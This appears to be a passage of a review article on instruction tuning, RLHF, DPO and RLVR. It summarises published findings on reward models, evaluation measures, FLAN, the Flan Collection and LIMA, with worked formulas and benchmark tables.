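# Instruction tuning and RLHF: what the published evidence shows about answer quality and where the gains stop

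## From text predictor to assistant: the training steps and the measures of a good answer

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default in its commercial service in January 2022, and the release of ChatGPT later that year made RLHF widely known. Developers have trained nearly every chatbot since then with some version of these methods.

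An assistant starts as a base model. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It then writes by picking one likely token after another. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to shape the base model into an assistant.

### Why a base model may not answer

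The pretraining objective does not distinguish an answer from any other likely continuation. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the base model GPT-3 a short piece of code with the question "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?" In one attempt, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, and stopped. This is a reasonable continuation, since questions about code often appear in exams, where the options come next. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts.

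A base model can also produce the right fact and still make a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office.

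### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains on these pairs with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. But developers now wrap every message in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers showing where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. They also leave the prompt out of the training loss, so the model learns to produce only the answers.

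Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a review is favourable. Researchers hope the model learns to follow instructions in general, and they check this on held-out tasks, which are kinds of task left out of the training data. Writers use the terms loosely, and Lambert treats "instruction tuning" and "supervised fine-tuning" as synonyms. He estimates that around a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for the later stages, with returns diminishing quickly after that.

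### Learning from comparisons

Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct text to imitate. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the next step, therefore, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters indicate which they prefer. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

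A single comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not the reason. In one pair that Liu and colleagues reproduce, two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also the correct one. The rater may have rewarded the right name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution, and only a large number of other pairs could help determine which.

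A reward model turns such choices into a score. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, r, and train it on the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

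Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, rising to 88% at 2 points and 95% at 3. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point lower, so the model learns more from pairs it ranks wrongly.

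This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0. A high score means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, but it doesn't separately measure whether the answer is true. The formula also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale, which fails when raters disagree.

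### Optimising against the reward model

In the last step of RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually saved after supervised fine-tuning. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the model differs from the reference. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. KL is zero if the model's probabilities have not changed.

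The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the optimised model produces the higher-scoring answer over the other by a ratio of 73 to 27. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 88 to 12, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 to 1. A smaller β therefore moves the model further from the reference model and towards the highest-scoring answers, which reduces variety. Developers want some penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and hard optimisation tends to exploit its errors, a problem known as over-optimisation.

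The solution also shows that RLHF reweights answers the starting model could already produce, so an answer with a tiny starting probability needs a very high score to become common. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes the training, which used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert accepts this "elicitation" view for light post-training but doubts that it covers the heaviest recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and post-training budgets have grown a great deal since.

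### Two later methods: DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train directly on preference pairs. This is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. However, standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, and Raheja and Pochhi note that its KL constraint holds at the optimum but does not restrain the model before training reaches it.

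Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer to a maths problem is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Raters' preferences do not affect the reward, but the method works only where a program can check the answer, and Liu and colleagues add that such rewards do not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

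Developers now combine all of these. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training around ten specialist models with reinforcement learning and then teaching a single model to reproduce their skills. The gap between a base model and a released assistant therefore usually results from many steps, of which RLHF is only one.

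### What counts as a better answer

Studies of post-training use several measures, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. It reflects what people like, including clarity and layout, but it depends on the opponent, the raters and the prompts. A model with a 70% win rate against a weak opponent may still be wrong most of the time. In many newer tests another language model judges the answers, so the win rate also depends on that model's biases.

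Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that a model gets right. Factual precision is the share of a model's claims that are true. It needs to be measured together with recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model states, because a model can reach high precision by saying very little. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, and scored the facts separately from the formatting. On the simpler questions, the small model Ministral 3 3B produced a properly formatted list 76% of the time but scored only 5 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

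Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The confidence may be a figure the model writes in its response or the probability it assigns to its answer. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

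Willingness to answer is the share of questions that a model attempts, and it affects how the other figures should be interpreted. If one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another attempts 50 and gets 45 right, the first has the higher accuracy overall (60% against 45%), but the second is right more often when it answers (90% against 60%). Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Ouyang and colleagues met this problem when they told models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure. Their RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, so a score for truthfulness alone would have made them look better than they were. The paper reports separate figures for truthful answers and for answers that were both truthful and informative.

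### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

Researchers can measure what post-training adds by giving a base model and its tuned version the same test, but the base model can fail for two reasons. It may not have learned the answer, or it may have learned it but not give it in the form the grader expects, as when GPT-3 wrote exam options.

Researchers can reduce the second problem with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. A zero-shot prompt has none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B and found that three worked examples raised the base version's accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points. In a zero-shot comparison, much of that gain would have appeared to require tuning. Even with the examples, the base version wrote its reasoning in the required numbered steps at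 most 22% of the time.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the tester gets an answer from it. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues put nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions to 95 models in two ways. In the first test, the model had to name the correct option. In the second, the researchers turned each option into a plain statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Accuracy on the first test rose steeply with model size, and instruction-tuned models began to score higher on it than on the second test at much smaller sizes than base models did. Accuracy on the second test rose only slowly with size, and tuning made little difference. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model acts on preferences it already has. That is plausible, but the second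 test doesn't measure knowledge alone, because a sentence's wording also affects its probability.

The result can depend even on the grading software. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave 16 base and tuned models up to 20 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

On a set of competition-style maths problems, one grader scored the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points above the tuned version, while a second grader scored the same answers only 0.8 points apart, again in favour of the base version. On grade-school maths, the base version of Llama3-70B led the tuned version by 32.7 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but by only about 4 points with eight. These figures are weak evidence that tuning harms reasoning, because the base and tuned models also generated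 their answers differently. The base models used a method that forces each attempt to start with a different token, while the tuned models sampled at random, and varied attempts help when only one of twenty has to succeed.

Giving the base and tuned models identical prompts can instead bias the comparison against the tuned model. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same sentence-completion prompts for both, then retested 21 tuned models with questions in their own chat templates, in case the first format had put them at a disadvantage.

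Anyone comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore has to state the number of worked examples, the template, the method of reading off answers, the grader and the sampling method. Testers cannot always choose these freely. Token probabilities are unavailable for several commercial models, so *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, scores the answers that models write out in a prescribed format. The paper acknowledges that these scores may reflect instruction-following ability learned in post-training as well as regional knowledge.

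## FLAN and the Flan Collection: what more training tasks add

No training set can contain every request users will make, so instruction tuning is worthwhile mainly if it also improves answers to kinds of request that weren't in the training data. In 2021 researchers at Google tested this with FLAN, a model they tuned on dozens of language tasks written as instructions. The Flan Collection, a Google follow-up from 2023, raised the number of tasks to more than 1,800 and measured what the extra ones added. Both projects used base models that are now long out of date, and most of their tasks had short answers that a program could score. They also measured accuracy rather than which answers people prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues measured preference, raters favored InstructGPT over a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data.

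### Testing unfamiliar kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They grouped 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn a raw example into an instruction. For example, the model might be given a film review and asked whether it is favourable. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a review.

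A model trained on one translation dataset will probably do better on another, so a new dataset is not necessarily a new task. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole clusters of similar tasks. To test translation, they tuned a copy of the model only on other clusters, and they did the same with a separate copy for each cluster they tested. They also removed clusters that were too similar to the one being tested. For example, before testing natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed paraphrase detection.

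Passages from several test sets appeared in the base model's pretraining text. Wei and colleagues rescored FLAN on only the examples without this overlap and found no evidence that the overlap had substantially affected the results.

### How much FLAN improved on its base model

FLAN beat the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. For that count, Wei and colleagues used the prompt template that had worked best on a separate development set. The two models also had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. LaMDA-PT is a better baseline because it is the same model without the tuning.

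The figures below, from the FLAN paper, show both models on five held-out tests. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
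| French-to-English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On trivia, translation and sentiment, tuning raised the zero-shot score greatly, but only to about the level that the base model, LaMDA-PT, reached with a few worked examples. The base model already had the trivia answers and could translate. It needed some indication of which task to do, and either examples or instruction tuning could supply it. On inference and story tasks, FLAN did better than the base model even when the base model had examples. Some of that lead may reflect the prompts, since the researchers gave LaMDA-PT templates that others had optimised for GPT-3.

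Tuning helped much less on tasks that resemble text prediction. Across seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), FLAN beat its base model on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, FLAN scored 56.4 and the base model 57.0. Wei and colleagues argue that instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence, because the base model was trained to do that.

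Results from T0, a similar model described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), partly support this explanation. T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag with instructions in the prompt and 57.9% without them. However, removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, a coreference test. FLAN's large gain on StoryCloze also fits the explanation poorly, since choosing a story's ending is close to text prediction too.

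### Did the instructions matter?

FLAN's gains might have come from training on many datasets rather than from the instructions. To check, Wei and colleagues trained two versions without instructions. In one, the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In the other, each input began with the name of the task and dataset.

FLAN, trained with normal instructions, averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters. The version trained on bare inputs and outputs averaged 37.3, but some of its deficit probably came from the unfamiliar format, because it had never seen an instruction before the test. The version trained with dataset names is a fairer comparison, because the researchers also tested it with names in place of instructions. It scored 47.0, about eight points below FLAN. It did better than FLAN on inference, but largely because of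 one dataset with only 56 test examples. The wording of the tasks therefore accounts for a good part of FLAN's results, and training on many datasets isn't enough to explain them.

### Why tuning hurt smaller models, and why that did not last

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Tuning substantially improved scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 8 billion and the two smaller sizes. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

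Sanh and colleagues soon showed with T0 that 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold. They trained on a mixture of datasets similar to FLAN's, held out four kinds of task, and found gains at both 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger version matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size.

The T0 paper points to two differences that could explain why T0 improved where the small FLAN models got worse. T0 started from T5, a Google model that had first learned to fill in missing stretches of text and used a separate component to read the input. The T0 prompts were also more varied. One describes an administrator of the question site Quora who needs to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. No controlled experiment tested either explanation, but the result held up in the Flan Collection experiments, where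 more tasks improved held-out scores even for T5 models with well under a billion parameters.

### From 62 datasets to 1,800 tasks

FLAN's scores on held-out tasks were still rising at seven training clusters, the most its developers tried. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and trivia-style questions, then trained on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. Every added cluster except sentiment analysis raised the average score. But they added the clusters with the most datasets first, so the experiment doesn't show which cluster helped most. A separate test kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Training on up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved held-out performance by almost 10%.

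Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, extended this to many more tasks. They combined the FLAN and T0 datasets with Super-NaturalInstructions, a set of about 1,600 tasks from volunteer contributors, and added dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning data. They then tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection. The paper gives the total as 1,836 tasks in some places and 1,873 in others.

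Every subset included the same eight question-answering and inference tasks, so the researchers could track performance on tasks seen in training as the mixture grew. It peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and lost less. The researchers tested unseen tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and every model except the smallest did best with the full collection. A developer who cares about a few known tasks would therefore stop adding tasks much earlier than one who wants a general assistant.

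A log-linear gain means that each doubling of the number of tasks adds about the same number of points:

score = a + b · log₂(number of tasks)

Suppose that b is 1, so each doubling adds one point. Going from 100 tasks to 200 adds a point, and so does going from 1,600 to 3,200. But the second increase takes 1,600 new tasks instead of 100, so each new task contributes a sixteenth as much. The experiment went from 8 tasks to 1,836, which is nearly eight doublings. Repeating that improvement would take nearly eight more, for a total of about 420,000 tasks. A log-linear curve never flattens completely, so performance can be "still improving" long after the gains are too small to justify adding tasks.

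### Tasks are not equal units

Longpre and colleagues also removed parts of their recipe one at a time, using the T5 model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training mixture | Familiar tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
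| Without input inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 |

Input inversion swaps the two halves of a training example, so a model trained to answer questions is also trained to produce a question from an answer. Removing it made no difference to zero-shot performance on familiar tasks but lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points, the largest drop on that measure. Inversion can add variety to the training data without a new dataset.

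Training on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples improved both few-shot and zero-shot performance. Longpre and colleagues had expected the worked examples to improve few-shot performance but hurt zero-shot performance.

The curve for task number counts every task equally, but some sources of tasks helped more than others. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 1,550 of the collection's tasks, or roughly 85%. When the researchers weighted all sources equally, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.3 on MMLU. Leaving out Super-NaturalInstructions lowered this to 46.8, while leaving out the much smaller set of original FLAN tasks lowered it to 45.7. A model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions alone scored 35.6, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on FLAN's 62 datasets.

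Longpre and colleagues warn that a model may stop benefiting from more tasks from the same source, and that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help without attention to diversity and quality. They also cite the developers of OPT-IML, a similar project, who found that Super-NaturalInstructions had limited benefits for held-out tasks and linked this to the dataset's unusual format.

Format also affects the comparison in the other direction. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, tested T0 on their own held-out tasks, with a detailed definition and two worked examples in each prompt. T0 scored 32.3, barely above the untuned T5 model's 30.2. Tk-Instruct, a model of the same size that they had tuned on prompts in this style, scored 62.0. They suspect that the mismatch in prompt style held T0 back. If so, scores on held-out tasks depend partly on how closely the test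 prompts resemble the training prompts.

### Separating tasks, examples and variety

Adding a task to a training set usually adds examples too, so either could cause an improvement. Wang and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on up to 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. Their scores, like those for T0 and Tk-Instruct above, are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A wrong answer can score well if it shares many words with the right one, although in their checks ROUGE-L closely tracked human judgements of whole models.

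Performance rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to all 757. Adding examples beyond about 64 per task, or fewer than 50,000 across the full set, did not improve it further. More tasks could also partly substitute for a larger model. T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128.

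Even so, training on other tasks did not fully replace training on the task itself. When Wang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model directly on 1,000 examples of each test task, it scored 74.3, more than 12 points above Tk-Instruct. Later experiments with very small datasets addressed a separate question, how few examples can produce a good general assistant.

The evidence on wording the same task in different ways is less consistent. FLAN's developers found that going from one template per dataset to ten made almost no difference. For T0, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as writing a question to fit an answer, raised it on 9 of 11. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's prompts helped because they varied more than FLAN's. Paraphrases may add little, while a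 prompt that changes the task has an effect closer to that of a new task.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided the problem of defining a task by using an artificial one. Each instruction told a small model to replace the first occurrence of one string of letters in a longer sequence with another string. They kept the training set at a million examples and changed only the number of different rules. With fewer than 300 rules, the model never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each. This changed abruptly at around 400 rules, and with 1,000 or more the model always learned to apply new ones.

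The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. When all the training rules came from one narrow family, such as strings of repeated letters, the model scored zero on unrestricted rules. Training on a mixture of three narrow families let it generalise, provided there were enough rules. With 1,000 rules, performance also dropped steeply when a few rules took up most of the examples, but with 10,000 or more it hardly changed.

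Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from diversity when they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a pretrained model, to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement. The figure of 400 is specific to this puzzle and is not a target for real instruction data. But because they kept the total number of examples constant, the experiment is unusually clear evidence that variety itself helps.

### Does the number of tasks still predict gains?

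Researchers still use FLAN's data in controlled experiments. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), for example, used 37 of its tasks to tune publicly available base models. But recent work on supervised fine-tuning focuses less on the number of tasks than on the content of the data and how well it suits the base model. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different datasets. How predictable the training text was to the base model consistently indicated how much the model would improve, often better than the text's superficial similarity to the benchmark did. Some combinations of training data and test task worked well for every model, while others varied a great deal between models. The same task may therefore help one base model more than another, which a count of tasks does not show.

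Selecting data for diversity is not always reliable either. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) compared methods of selecting examples from Dolly, an open instruction dataset, and tested the resulting models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With 3,000 examples, random selection scored 36.4, selection for task diversity scored 35.0, and a weighted version of the diversity method scored 37.1. With 6,000 examples, all three scored 35.6. Training on all 13,500 examples gave the lowest score, 34.0.

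Diversity in training data can mean several things. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of controlling it. More varied instructions, the focus of most earlier methods, improved performance, but performance correlated more strongly with variety in the words of the answers.

The clearest recent evidence that more tasks help comes from reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR). In RLVR, a task is usually an "environment", a program that generates problems and checks the answers. For example, an environment might generate lists of numbers for the model to sort, with longer lists as the model improves. Since each environment can generate unlimited problems, researchers can add tasks without adding data.

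Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Larger collections consistently improved results for all four, including the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They also took a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original data and trained it on 400 environments. Its average over six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.5 points, despite using more than three times the compute.

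Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *InternBootcamp*, found that performance improved almost linearly as the number of training tasks rose from 8 to 512. Every run used the same batch size, so a model trained on more tasks saw fewer problems from each. In the 8-task runs, the model soon got nearly every problem either always right or always wrong, which left little to learn from, and the researchers stopped training early. In the 512-task mixture, the model learned three tasks that it could not learn in isolation. The study is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks because, although the test problems were new, some of their task types may have appeared in training.

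In the same project, reinforcement learning on the full set of tasks raised a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 24.4 to 46.9 on the project's own test, but its average on nine other benchmarks rose only from 42.3 to 43.0. Supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model on 55,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, plus 11,000 maths examples, raised that average to 53.2. Reinforcement learning after that raised it to 61.8. The tasks added little outside their own domain until the model had also learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

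These experiments suggest that variety still helps newer models, but they used reinforcement learning and fairly small models by current standards, so they do not directly update FLAN's curve for supervised fine-tuning. They also suggest that separate tasks are only one source of variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combined environments into harder composite problems. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones.

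## LIMA and its tests: how much a thousand examples can teach

FLAN and its successors showed the value of adding tasks. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and several universities asked how few examples it takes to turn a base model into a good general assistant. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that tuning only teaches the model which of the many formats in its pretraining data to use with users. They named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It implies that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself.

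The hypothesis and the corollary need not both be true. Extra examples might fail to help because they are repetitive or badly written, even if the model still has a lot to learn.

### A thousand chosen examples

LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", is Meta's base model LLaMA 65B tuned on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

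The LIMA researchers wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out text while its answers got better, so the researchers picked the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts.

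### What raters preferred

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

Most of the models compared with LIMA were built on different base models, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from tuning. The exception used the same base model, LLaMA 65B, tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, an earlier instruction dataset. Raters tended to prefer LIMA to this model too. This shows that 1,000 careful examples can beat 52,000 weaker ones, but leaves open whether 52,000 careful examples would work better still.

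Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of quantity directly by tuning a smaller LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and having ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not raise the grade, but filtering the answers for quality raised it by half a point.

A few examples could also teach a specific format. LIMA's training set had no conversations longer than one exchange, and in live tests the model failed to do what the user asked in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 longer dialogues to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%.

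### Why a preference test could not settle the question

Many of LIMA's test prompts asked for things like parenting advice, recipes or comedy sketches. Raters can judge whether such answers are clear and useful, but testing a claim about ability also requires questions that a model can get wrong. The online forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticises the paper for reporting no benchmark results. Their absence leaves most of the corollary untested, but is only weak evidence that it is false.

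Preference tests may also reward qualities unrelated to careful selection. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues simply took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. With GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as judges, models tuned on these examples beat models tuned on LIMA's curated set. The researchers suggest that long answers may contain more for a model to learn, but the judges may also favour longer answers.

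*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) provides the clearest test of the gap between preference and ability. The researchers tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, and preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

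Preference and accuracy were more closely aligned on multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The copy tuned on the task was more accurate (36% against 21%) and more often preferred (57% against 20%).

### Style settles early, but maths keeps improving

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or more where the data allowed. They tested maths, multi-hop questions, coding and the following of precise instructions. In each case, performance roughly followed a power law:

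P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so the curve gives these scores:

| Maths examples | Score on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5% |
| 1,000 | 48.0% |
| 7,500 (the full training set) | 62.4% |

Each doubling multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095. Going from 100 examples to 200 adds 3.4 points, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 4.5, but each new example adds less than the last, as with added tasks. The curve cannot hold beyond about 280,000 examples, where it would pass 100%.

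The gains varied widely by task. On coding, b was 23.43 for the same model, so doubling the data raised the score by only 3% of its current value. Gains on multi-hop questions followed much the same pattern as those on maths. Instruction following improved less predictably, and it improved faster when the dataset resembled the test.

To find out what models learned from the extra examples, the researchers had GPT-4o label the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is the main evidence that models learn style early. The researchers also report that total mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, but this adds little because both correlations were high and came from only four versions of each model.

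Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar split when they tuned LLaMA models of up to 33 billion parameters for *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. General chat ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly. Maths kept improving with more data at every model size, while coding clearly kept improving only in the largest model.

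Studies disagree on whether stronger base models benefit more from extra data. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that better LLaMA models gained less from each doubling of GSM8K examples. But in the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted to Llama-3, doubling from 1,000 examples adds about 5.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4.7 for the 8-billion one.

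### Can tuning add facts?

The hypothesis also concerns knowledge, so Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training cutoff. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tuned the model on the direct questions and their answers.

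The base model's score on direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, but it had trained on those questions. The two-step questions are a better test, and its score on them rose from 12% to 37%. A copy that the researchers had first tuned to reason in steps, using older facts, reached 55%.

The difference was larger when the researchers put the news event in the prompt instead of training the models on it. The base model answered 34% of the two-step questions, and the copy tuned for reasoning answered 71%. Much of what tuning added here was the ability to use an available fact.

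### How much of the gain is superficial?

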